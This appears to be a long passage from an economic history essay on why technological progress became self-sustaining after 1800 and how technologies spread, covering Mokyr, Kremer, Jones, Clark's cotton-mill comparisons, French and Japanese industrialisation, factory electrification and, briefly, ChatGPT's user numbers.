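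Invention may also have become a job. The economist Walker Hanlon uses patents to show that engineers emerged as a profession during the industrial revolution and changed how people did design work. Professional engineers look for improvements because clients pay them to, and they get better at it with practice. Earlier generations may have been just as curious but had nobody to pay them for it.

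France is the obvious comparison, because it had many inventors and its educated people shared the belief in progress. Howes suspects that the French invented a good deal but their inventions affected smaller parts of the economy. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, compared French and British patents and found that British inventors worked more often in technologies that helped inventors in other fields. This could have made Britain's economy grow faster even if the French were just as keen to improve things.

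The best way to separate the two explanations would be to find people in the same trade, facing the same prices, some of whom met an inventor by chance. Historians might find them among orphans whom parishes assigned to masters, since these children had little choice of master. If those assigned to inventors later invented more than the rest, both in their master's trade and in others, Howes would have much stronger evidence.

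There has already been a test of the opposite case, where the reward changes and people's outlook stays the same. From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave prizes for farm machinery at its annual shows. For part of the period, it rotated the categories on a fixed schedule, so it wasn't choosing them because they looked promising that year. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) found that the prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents. Medals had more effect than money, as McCloskey would expect if inventors cared about respect. But by 1839 most of the entrants had grown up among people who improved machines, so we can't infer from their response whether a medal would have made a weaver in 1600 think of changing his loom.

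## How technological progress became self-sustaining after 1800

By 1800 productivity in England had been rising slowly for about two centuries. Roman growth may have lasted longer than that before it faded, so nobody alive in 1800 could have known that Britain's would last. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Enflo and Hassler, 2025) reports that income per head in Britain and Sweden has since grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 47 years. In the four centuries before about 1700, important inventions such as the printing press had brought neither country much lasting gain.

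A new outlook or bigger rewards may explain why more people in Britain began to improve things, but not why they didn't run short of improvements to make, as Lin thinks the Chinese did after the burst of invention under the Song dynasty.

### Knowing why a technique works

Joel Mokyr thinks earlier bursts of invention faded because people knew that their techniques worked but not why. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth requires.

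Mokyr (2001), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, divides useful knowledge into instructions, such as recipes and drawings, and knowledge of nature, which explains why the instructions work. He calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its epistemic base. If the base is narrow, people know little more than that the technique works. They can't easily tell which steps matter, so they struggle to adapt the technique to new materials or uses. They also waste effort on projects that can't succeed, such as perpetual motion machines. Mokyr says ships, guns, pumps and textile machines all improved in bursts before 1750 and then levelled off.

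He finds the decades after 1820 more remarkable than the famous inventions of 1760 to 1800, which could have been one more short-lived burst. But engineers went on to develop high-pressure steam engines, hot-air blast for iron furnaces and the telegraph, and after 1840 manufacturers and farmers increasingly used chemistry and physics. Scientists learned from the new devices and engineers learned from the scientists, so science and technology improved together.

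### The electric telegraph

People could send messages by electricity before they understood the principle that made the electric telegraph practical. In 1809 Samuel von Soemmering built a telegraph in Bavaria with a separate wire for each letter. Current in a wire released bubbles in a tank of acidified water at the far end, where somebody watched which wire bubbled. The device worked, but few people would have paid to run two dozen wires between cities.

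Around 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Oersted noticed that an electric current made a nearby compass needle turn. Scientists as eminent as Coulomb had believed that electricity and magnetism were unrelated. A needle could swing left or right, so a few wires could now carry the whole alphabet. But in 1825 the English mathematician Peter Barlow tried this and found that the effect weakened so much over 200 feet of wire that he declared the idea impracticable.

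In 1827 the German physicist Georg Ohm published the rule that explains Barlow's failure. The current equals the battery's voltage divided by the total resistance of the wire and the battery. The table applies the rule to three batteries, assuming that one small cell gives 1 volt and has a resistance of 1 ohm. The large cell uses as much metal as 25 small ones, which cuts its resistance to 0.04 ohms but leaves its voltage at 1 volt.

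| Battery | Current through a short wire (0.1 ohms) | Current through a long wire (100 ohms) |
|---|---|---|
| One small cell | 0.91 amps | 0.01 amps |
| One large cell | 7.1 amps | 0.01 amps |
| 25 small cells in a row | 1.0 amps | 0.20 amps |

The large cell works seven times as well as the row of small ones on a workbench. Through a long wire, however, it works no better than a single small cell, and the row works twenty times as well as either. An inventor who patiently improved his battery on the bench would therefore have ended up with the wrong one for a long wire.

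In 1831 the American Joseph Henry powered an electromagnet through more than a thousand feet of wire with a battery of 25 small cells. In England, William Cooke could not get his telegraph to work over long wires until he teamed up with the physicist Charles Wheatstone, who knew Ohm's law. They took out a patent in 1837, and within two years they had a line running along 13 miles of railway.

Scientific understanding mattered again when engineers laid telegraph cables under the sea. In 1858 Wildman Whitehouse, the electrician in charge of the first Atlantic cable, tried to force signals through it with about 2,000 volts, and the cable failed within weeks. The physicist William Thomson, who had worked out why pulses blur in a long cable, recommended weak currents and a very sensitive detector, and the cable laid in 1866 lasted.

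Henry seems to have found his arrangement by experiment, without having read Ohm. This is consistent with Mokyr's account, because he counts engineers' and craftsmen's findings as part of the epistemic base. Counting them is fair to mechanics, but it makes his account hard to test, since a historian can always say that an invention that led to others must have had a wide base. Mokyr admits that his explanation, "not enough was known", sounds like a tautology. One of his own examples, Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, a spinning machine of 1825, also fits poorly because it owed much more to mechanical skill than to any new understanding of nature.

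### Winners, losers and creative destruction

Mokyr's other condition is that a society tolerates the losses new techniques cause. Enflo and Hassler explain that Parliament gave people with opposing interests a place to reach compromises, where earlier institutions had let the privileged block change. This account fits landowners and manufacturers better than the croppers of Yorkshire, most of whom could not vote. British industry may have needed the losers only to be too weak to stop it, whether or not they accepted it.

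Knowing why something works can also win over people who would otherwise resist it. Enflo and Hassler give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and Enflo and Hassler think doctors might have listened sooner if he had been able to show them the bacteria.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half of the prize for a 1992 model of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction. A firm with the best product can charge more than its costs. A patent stops rivals from copying the product, but they can still invent a better one and take the whole market. Firms fund research in the hope of earning these temporary profits. If they expect to stay ahead for longer, they spend more on research, but the more they all spend, the sooner somebody overtakes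 the leader. Research settles at the level where these two effects balance.

A society can end up with too little research, because later inventors build on an idea without paying the firm that had it first. It can also end up with too much, because a firm with a slightly better product takes all of its rival's profit while adding little for customers.

The model explains how an economy can grow steadily even as individual firms fail. In the United States, more than a tenth of companies close every year and about as many open. If each innovation raises productivity by 10 per cent and one arrives every five years on average, productivity grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, however many firms fail. But the model assumes that the hundredth innovation will add as large a percentage as the first, which is what needs explaining if earlier bursts faded. The economist Timothy Taylor argues on his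 blog, Conversable Economist (2025), that the Nobel committee overstated its case, since economists still can't tell a country how to raise its growth rate by even half a percentage point.

### More people, more ideas

Other economists have tried to state exactly when progress feeds on itself. Many of them start from an equation for the number of new ideas that people find in a year:

new ideas per year = δL^λA^φ

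L is the number of people and A is the level of technology, which counts all the ideas found so far. δ measures how inventive people are. If λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they find fewer than that because some of them discover the same thing. φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, negative if new ideas are harder to find because people found the easy ones first, and zero if the two effects cancel out. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) uses this equation with L as the number of people looking for ideas, but it is simpler to count everyone.

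Mokyr's account amounts to a claim about φ, which measures how existing technology affects the rate of further discovery. When people know little about why their techniques work, each improvement leaves less to find, so φ is low. Broader knowledge raises φ because one discovery suggests others.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λA^(φ − 1). In a Malthusian economy, L also depends on A. Suppose landowners receive a share α of output. One per cent more people on the same land then lowers income per head by about α per cent, while 1 per cent better technology raises it by 1 per cent. If births and deaths hold income at subsistence, 1 per cent better technology eventually supports about 1/α per cent more people, so L is proportional to A^(1/α). In the valley with the new plough, α was a half, so a technique 1.2 times as good supported 1.2², or 1.44, times as many people.

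Putting this into the growth rate gives the main result:

growth rate of A varies as A^(φ + λ/α − 1)

Growth speeds up if the exponent is above zero and slows down if it is below. When α is 1/3 and λ is 1, the exponent is φ + 2. Everything in the table starts at 1.

| Technology | People | New ideas per year if φ = 0 | Growth rate if φ = 0 | New ideas per year if φ = −2 | Growth rate if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
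| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

If φ is 0, doubling the level of technology quadruples its growth rate, so the next doubling takes a quarter as long. If one doubling takes 6,000 years, the next three take 1,500, 375 and 94 years. People in the first 6,000 years would hardly notice any progress. Their wishes, laws and talents don't have to change before the takeoff, because the same rule applies throughout. If φ is −2, ideas become harder to find so quickly that an eightfold increase in population only keeps the growth rate constant.

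On this view, a long stall needs no special explanation. Earlier bursts of growth are harder to explain, because growth in the table never fades. Jones suggests that civilisations set up institutions that rewarded inventors but later lost those institutions, and population growth then caught up with technology. He adds that such institutions achieve more in a large population because more people can respond to the reward.

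### When births stopped following income

If φ is 0, technology in this example would become infinitely advanced after 8,000 years, so one of the assumptions has to fail. The first to fail is the assumption that population keeps up with technology. With α at 1/3, population must grow by 3 per cent a year to offset a 1 per cent annual improvement in technology, but world population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per head rises.

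Parents then began to have fewer children. Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) offers an explanation. In their model, a growing population slowly speeds up technological progress. At first, parents use any extra income to raise more children. But as technology changes faster, education becomes more valuable, because educated people adapt better to new methods. Parents then spend more time on each child and, because their time is limited, have fewer children.

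Jones's model produces a similar fall in births without schooling. As wages rise, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children, and eventually they have fewer. The dates don't fit Galor and Weil's model perfectly either. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country had much industry or mass schooling. In England they did not fall decisively until the 1870s, a century after Arkwright's first mill. Schooling probably explains part of the change, but something else must have started it in France.

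Once births no longer follow income, population grows at some rate n that technology doesn't determine. The growth rate of technology, δL^λA^(φ − 1), can then be constant only if L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^(1 − φ). If g is the growth rate of technology, this means that λn = (1 − φ)g, or

g = λn/(1 − φ)

This applies only if φ is below 1. Jones uses 3/4 for λ and 1/2 for φ, so if population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.5 per cent. With α at 1/3, the crowding of the land reduces growth by a third of a percentage point, and income per head grows by about 1.2 per cent.

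If n is zero, growth fades. Suppose φ is 0 and a constant population adds 2 units a year to a technology level of 100. Growth is 2 per cent at first, 1 per cent after 50 years and half a per cent after 150, though people still get richer every year. Moving more of the population into research can delay this slowdown for a time. In these models, progress sustains itself only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing, which is why some forecasters worry about falling births.

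### Kremer's evidence

If technology limits population and more people find more ideas, population growth should have sped up as population got larger. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this with estimates of world population since one million BC. In 5000 BC there were about 5 million people, and the population was growing by 0.03 per cent a year. In 1500 there were 425 million, growing by 0.25 per cent, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent. Over the whole period, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. The pattern broke down after about 1970, as would be expected once people had fewer children as they got richer.

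Kremer also looked for values of λ and φ that fit both the ancient pattern and modern growth. Assuming that technology now grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, he got 6/5 for λ and 2/5 for φ. Both are well above what a takeoff requires. A λ above 1 means that twice as many people find more than twice as many ideas, perhaps because they can specialise and learn from one another.

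Ideas cross borders, so larger countries need not be richer. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had been cut off from each other's ideas. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. He assumed that all four began with the same population density, so larger regions had more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24.

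| Region | Land (million square km) | People per square km around 1500 | Density Kremer's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model does well for Australia and Tasmania, where it predicts almost no change in 11,500 years. For the Americas, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer notes that his estimate is at the low end of those available, so the true error may be larger. He suggests that land quality or the date of separation might explain some of the error.

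Four regions are also a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. Either difference could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. Within the Old World, the theory does poorly at explaining particular centuries. China had far more people under the Qing than under the Song, but invented less. Kremer accepts that institutions may matter more than population over short periods, which in this theory can last several centuries.

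### How much of the data is guesswork

Kremer took most of his world population figures up to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Their estimates for dates before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology, and later ones on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

Other data sets confirm less than they seem to. The economist Angus Maddison's figures for world output are the best known, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that he relied heavily on the same atlas for his population estimates before 1500. Bradford DeLong's series goes back a million years. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong found that income and population growth had risen together between about 1850 and 1950, and used that relationship to estimate the missing ancient incomes from ancient population growth.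 Anyone who uses DeLong's series to test whether population and income were connected will therefore find the connection he assumed.

Kremer has a reasonable defence against random errors in the population estimates. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly and counts against his theory. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates. And the acceleration is too large for such errors to explain. Population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1. If the population in 10,000 BC was 1 million or 16 million, rather than the estimated 4 million, the rate would be 0.05 or 0.02 per cent, still far below the 0.9 per cent a year between 1800 and 1990.

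The data are much less useful for deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*, fits a single smooth curve to Maddison's figures for total output and concludes that there was never any stagnation or takeoff, even in western Europe. He is right that such a curve can look like a long stall followed by a sudden rise, as in the example with φ at 0. But Maddison has only a few estimates from before 1500, and a smooth curve through a few guesses can't rule out a jump between them. Nielsen's curve also tracks total output, which can grow while income per head stays flat. England has much better records, in which Bouscasse and colleagues found both a long stall and a later acceleration. Kremer himself finds some sign of a break around 1800 if he leaves out the most recent decades. He suggests people may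 have come upon a group of related inventions at once, with an unusually high φ, which is close to what Mokyr describes.

### Whether industrialisation was bound to happen

In many growth models, the takeoff was inevitable. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki 2022) puts the models of Galor and Weil, Jones, and Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in this group. Hansen and Prescott assume that production methods that need little land improve steadily even before anyone uses them, so they must eventually become profitable.

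In Jones's model, an industrial revolution was inevitable for a range of plausible parameter values, but the one that actually happened was not. The date depends heavily on how much of its output a society pays to inventors. In his simulation, this share rises from about 0.4 per cent in the nineteenth century to 5 per cent in the twentieth. If it had stayed at 0.4 per cent, the takeoff would have come more than 300 years later.

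He attributes this share to property rights, but he didn't measure it. He assumed the figure for the twentieth century, and for earlier periods he chose whatever value made the simulated population match the estimates. The share therefore also reflects anything else that made people more inventive, including Mokyr's useful knowledge and the habit of improvement that Howes describes. This makes the simulation weak evidence that property rights explain the timing, although it is good evidence that population growth alone doesn't.

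Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, go further and argue that takeoff needs no special cause. (This is the economist Abigail Devereaux, not the historian who wrote about Rome.) In their model, people make new goods by modifying or combining up to four existing ones, and each combination has a small fixed chance of producing something worthwhile. Ten goods give 385 possible combinations, 20 give 6,195 and 40 give 102,090, so doubling the number of goods multiplies the combinations by about 16. The number of goods grows slowly for a very long time and then explodes. Koppl and colleagues conclude that takeoff was certain to come eventually, and that its start in England was "largely accidental". In the model, rulers who seize inventions can lower the chance of success, but this only delays takeoff.

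Takeoff is certain in this model because of its assumptions. One is that the number of goods never falls, although the Tasmanians lost tools that their ancestors had made. A bigger problem is that somebody has to try the combinations. If the possibilities multiply by 16 while the number of people doubles, most will go untried, and the growth of knowledge will depend on how many people are looking and how well they choose. As Mokyr points out, a person who knows why things work can ignore most of the useless combinations. Koppl and colleagues also chose their numbers to fit world output since AD 1, so the fit can't confirm that the takeoff was inevitable.

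In other models a society can stay poor for ever. In Robert Lucas's model, income takes off only if some outside event speeds up the growth of people's skills. Aoki models Pomeranz's argument about coal and colonies. In Aoki's model, farming families make cloth and tools in their spare time, but this part-time work is assumed never to lead to better methods. Only full-time manufacturers improve their methods, and there are none until the land can feed people who don't farm. A sudden large gain in land, such as Britain made through coal and American cotton, frees some farmers to manufacture full-time, and growth begins. Without that gain, the economy stays as it was. The assumption about part-time work is doubtful, since the spinning jenny began as a machine for cottages.

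Whether a model makes industrialisation inevitable therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about how ideas arise, and we can't determine which assumption is right from a single takeoff. Mokyr takes a middle position. He calls an event contingent if it needs many separate causes that don't reliably occur together. If industrialisation needed five conditions and a society had an even chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all five would be about 3 per cent if they were independent, but 50 per cent if they always occurred together. He thinks that the telegraph was close to inevitable after Oersted's discovery, but that nobody could have predicted which fields of science would advance, or when.

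### Why being first proves little

The economic historian Nick Crafts argued in a 1977 article that we can learn very little from the fact that England industrialised before France. Inventions depend partly on luck, so the country more likely to industrialise first may not do so. England's lead therefore doesn't prove that it was more likely to lead, and historians who search for its decisive advantage may be trying to explain a result that came down to luck.

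A historian might think that one of two countries had a 60 per cent chance of being first and the other 40 per cent, without knowing which was which. Learning that England came first should make her only 60 per cent confident that England had the better chance. If the favourite's chance had been 90 per cent, she should be 90 per cent confident. A single result is informative only if the odds were very uneven, and historians disagree about whether they were.

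Rostow replied in 1978 that England's lead was "no random walk". He had a point if we count several results instead of one. In the 60–40 case, four independent breakthroughs that all came first in England would raise the historian's confidence to about 84 per cent. England did lead in smelting iron with coal, in steam pumps and in machine spinning. But these breakthroughs were not independent, because the same coal and skilled metalworkers contributed to more than one of them. And the French were the first to bleach cloth with chlorine, make soda from salt on an industrial scale and build a machine that made paper in a continuous sheet.

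Crafts's argument works best for countries as similar as England and France. Both had inventors, scientists and large textile industries, so luck could plausibly have decided which of them built the first successful cotton mills. Luck alone is a much less plausible explanation for why the Ottoman Empire didn't build them first, since very few of its people could read and it had hardly any printed books.

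## How fast technology has spread, from cotton mills to AI

Cotton-spinning factories spread quickly from Britain, where the first opened in 1771. France had one by 1778, the United States by 1791, Russia by 1793 and India by 1817, even though British law restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. But in 1911 Britain still had 40 per cent of the world's factory cotton spindles and supplied 81 per cent of net exports of yarn and cloth. Clark (1987) gives these figures in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* and asks why countries with the same machines and much lower wages could not compete.

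### The S-shaped curve

The share of people or firms using a new technique often rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual explanation is that people copy users they know. At the start there are few users to copy, and at the end there are few people left to persuade. If A is the share who have adopted the technique and r is a growth constant, then

increase in A per year = rA(1 − A)

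The solution is the logistic curve, in which t is the date and t₀ is the date when half have adopted:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

On this curve, the number of users per non-user, A/(1 − A), grows at the constant rate r. It rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, as adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes 4.39/r years. If r is 0.15 a year, that is about 29 years. Getting from 1 to 10 per cent takes 16 years at the same rate.

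In a 1957 article, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind to the spread of hybrid maize among American farmers. Adoption rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years in Iowa, and took about twice as long in Alabama. He found that farmers switched faster where the new seed added more to their profits, so r partly reflects how profitable a technique is.

The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology. If only a share K ever does, A/K replaces A inside the bracket of the first equation. We can't tell from early figures which case applies. Both cases in the table start at 1 per cent.

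| Years later | Everyone eventually adopts (r = 0.15) | Only a quarter ever adopt (r = 0.155) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| 40 | 80% | 24% |

After ten years no survey could tell these two technologies apart, but after forty years one is nearly everywhere and the other has stalled.

### Late starts and light use

One country may get its first telephone decades after another, which is a difference in adoption lag. Long after that, it may still make far fewer calls per person, which is a difference in how intensively the two countries use the technology.

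*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Many of these countries have no record of when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew over time. In their model, use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose use is still climbing steeply must have started late. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The two averages are close, but any error in the method would affect both.

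In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how much they used each technology had widened. In another version of the paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), they estimate that non-Western countries used technologies 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for the effect of income on demand. Using a technology half as much keeps a country behind for as long as the gap lasts, even though a country that only started forty years late can catch up.

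Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow an S-shaped logistic curve when measured by how much people use them. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100 per cent, but the number of calls can keep growing. They also found that countries that lead in one technology tend to lead in the others, so slow adoption is likely to stem from something about the country rather than about each technology.

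### The same cotton machines in different countries

Clark compared cotton mills around 1910, when most mills outside North America bought their machines from Lancashire and many also hired managers from there. A Chinese mill worker earned about 11 per cent of the British wage. Given the prices of labour, machinery and coal, a mill in China should have earned 22 per cent a year on its capital when a British mill selling in the same market earned 8 per cent.

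Actual profits were lower because each worker in a low-wage country tended so few machines. Clark combined looms and spindles into "loom-equivalents", weighting each by the labour it needed in Britain. The last column of the table shows the weekly wages a mill paid to run the machines that one English worker could handle.

| Place | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Wages for one English worker's machines |
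|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 |
| France | $3.70 | 1.11 | $6.80 |
| Greece | $1.38 | 0.46 | $6.12 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 |

A Greek worker earned little more than a quarter of an English worker's wage, but a Greek mill still paid more in wages than an English mill to run the same machines. Only the three Asian countries had clearly lower labour costs than Britain, and they were the only low-wage countries that competed with it abroad.

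Some of this gap comes from differences in equipment and product mix. When Clark compared ten kinds of machine, British workers still tended about three times as many machines as Indian or Chinese workers, but only about twice as many as Japanese workers.

An economist would expect a mill to hire more people per machine where labour is cheap. But this saves money only if the extra workers save something else, for instance by getting more output from each machine. Suppose they raise it by a fraction u. Clark shows that, as a multiple of the British workforce per machine, the largest number of extra workers this could justify is

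u × (1 + z × British wage / local wage)

where z is the interest cost of British machinery divided by British labour costs, or 0.23. If Chinese mills had got 15 per cent more from each machine, the result would be 0.15 × (1 + 0.23 × 5.00/0.54), or 0.47. They actually had 3.25 extra workers for every British one, so this explains less than 15 per cent of the difference. In fact, Chinese machines produced less per hour than British ones.

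Inexperience doesn't explain the gap either. Mills in the American South expanded almost as fast as those in China and hired farm families who had never worked in a factory, but Chinese mills employed more than five times as many workers per machine. People from poor countries don't seem to have been less capable, since about 28 per cent of workers in the northern American mills came from Poland, Portugal, Greece or Italy, where mills needed three to six times as many people per machine as in New England.

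Clark concluded that something in the local environment or culture held workers back. Some of his evidence seems to show that they were content with what they had. In the 1920s the textile expert Arno Pearse watched two spinning frames in Bombay for three minutes without seeing a broken thread, but the operatives refused to mind more than one side of a frame. They told him they were satisfied with their wages, and that taking on more machines would be unfair when so many men had no work.

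But at another mill, Pearse reported that workers would take more spindles only at the full rate of pay. Workers who hold out for more money care about it, and a worker who fears that his friends will lose their jobs has a good reason to refuse. This is closer to blocking than to a lack of motivation, though an American visitor, Charles Moser, thought that even higher earnings would not have persuaded the workers. Similar disputes broke out in richer countries over larger numbers of machines. Indian weavers resisted minding two looms instead of one, and British weavers resisted six instead of four.

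Clark settled on "culture" by ruling out other explanations, so the word covers anything he failed to measure. He may have dismissed management too quickly. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai, and productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. That gain is far too small to close a gap like the one in 1910, but it shows that owners can have modern machines without knowing how to run a mill well.

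### French mills learn to be factories

The first French mill owners had machines but no established way to organise a factory around them, because spinners had worked at home. Owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved easily from one to the next, carry water power to several floors, and stop the vibration from shaking the walls apart. They needed daylight at every spindle and had to guard against fires in the cotton dust. They also had to decide how to pay workers whose speed depended on everyone else's.

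Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used government surveys of 340 cotton mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840 to trace how owners learned this. Revenue per worker, adjusted for prices, rose by 82 per cent between the surveys. All of these mills had already adopted mechanical spinning, so the increase came after adoption.

Most of the productivity growth came from the disappearance of bad mills. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile, but by 1840 the gap had narrowed to 3.2 times. Owners rarely managed to fix poor mills. Only 5 per cent of the mills in the first survey survived to the second, and new owners built better ones.

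Machines improved during these decades too, so Juhász and colleagues compared spinning with metalworking and paper-making. Both industries received new techniques from Britain but had used factories or large workshops for centuries. Their productivity also rose, but the best and worst plants improved together, and more of the old plants survived (38 per cent in metalworking and 12 per cent in paper). The survey of paper mills dates from 1794, so those mills had twelve more years to fail.

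The mill buildings provide the most direct evidence of trial and error. Among 59 mills with recorded dimensions, those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later builders settled on about three floors and a length roughly twice the width. These records probably overrepresent large and successful mills, which would hide some early failures.

In 1806, the younger half of the mills were 58 per cent more productive than the older half, and newer equipment did not account for the difference. If owners had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have done best. The owners of the younger mills had been able to see other people's mistakes before they built. Mills also did better when they were close to a highly productive one, though this pattern had mostly faded by 1840.

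The French mill owners lacked knowledge, which is easy to overlook as a lack of means because they had the machinery. They had invested their own money and were hardly short of motivation. A visitor who counted spindles in 1806 would have thought that France had the new technology, although most of the mills he saw would fail.

### Technical books in Japanese

Japan's rulers wanted Western industry from the 1850s, but the country's exports changed little for decades. In 1883, fifteen years after a new government took power, 80 per cent of exports were still primary products. The share of manufactures then tripled in thirteen years and stayed at around 60 per cent until the Second World War.

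Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that Japanese entrepreneurs were held back by a lack of technical books they could read. The researchers searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 per cent of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese had no words for much of the machinery, so the government produced a large dictionary of technical terms to make translation possible. It also paid for translations and employed 74 per cent of the translators. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

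If the books mattered, industries that had more to learn from British technology should have gained more from them. Juhász and colleagues measured this by comparing the words in each industry's English manuals with those in British patents from 1780 to 1852. Suppose we count only the words "spindle", "steam" and "wood", and the patents use them 4, 3 and 0 times. A cotton manual that uses them 3, 4 and 0 times gets a score of

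(3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Each five is the square root of the sum of the squares of one set of counts. The fives stop a long manual from scoring higher just because it is long. A charcoal manual with counts of 0, 3 and 4 would score 0.36.

In Japan, exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry that scored one standard deviation higher on the measure, and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only after the translations were made. It was weaker in countries that used the four European languages, and on average absent elsewhere, including the rest of Asia. That makes it harder to credit cheap labour or free trade, which other Asian countries also had. The measure also doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so it can't simply reflect what their manufacturers already wanted to know.

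Still, Japan is the only country that went from few technical books to many in so short a time, and it was also building railways, banks and schools, so it is hard to tell how much the books contributed. Juhász and colleagues suggest that such books may have been necessary for industry to spread. India had steam-powered mills under British managers without a large technical literature in Indian languages, so the books weren't necessary for running a mill. Translation probably mattered more to people who wanted to start firms without foreign managers.

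The books did not remove every difference either. By 1910 a Japanese spindle or loom produced nearly as much as a British one, but Japanese mills needed two to four times as many workers per machine, depending on which of Clark's measures is used.

### Why electric motors took forty years

American factory owners were slow to gain from electricity, even though they faced no language barrier. The light bulb dates from 1879. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, around 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery.

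In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around it and drove them with belts that all ran at the same speed (History News Network). The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

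The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. An owner could then place machines in the order of the work, use a single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and an owner with a sound old one had little reason to abandon it. Owners changed over as buildings wore out and electricity became cheaper, so for many of them the lack of payoff lasted only as long as the old building. David linked about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

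Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) shows that the switch from steam to electricity closely followed an S-curve. Electric motors made up 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 50 per cent in 1920 and 78 per cent in 1929. Electricity had overtaken steam by about 1920. The rise from 1899 to 1920 implies an r of 0.14 a year, which correctly predicts the 1929 share. At that rate, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent should have taken about 31 years.

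In a 1989 version of his argument, David wrote that a person in 1900 could fairly have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt suggested that firms were by then benefiting from years of reorganisation. But two technologies give little basis for a rule about how long the delay should last.

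### Access, use and output in AI

People gained access to AI far faster than to any of these machines. OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, counted about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Users already had phones and computers, so they needed no new equipment. But the count includes people who ask one question a week as well as people who use the program throughout every working day, so it shows very little about how much each person uses ChatGPT.

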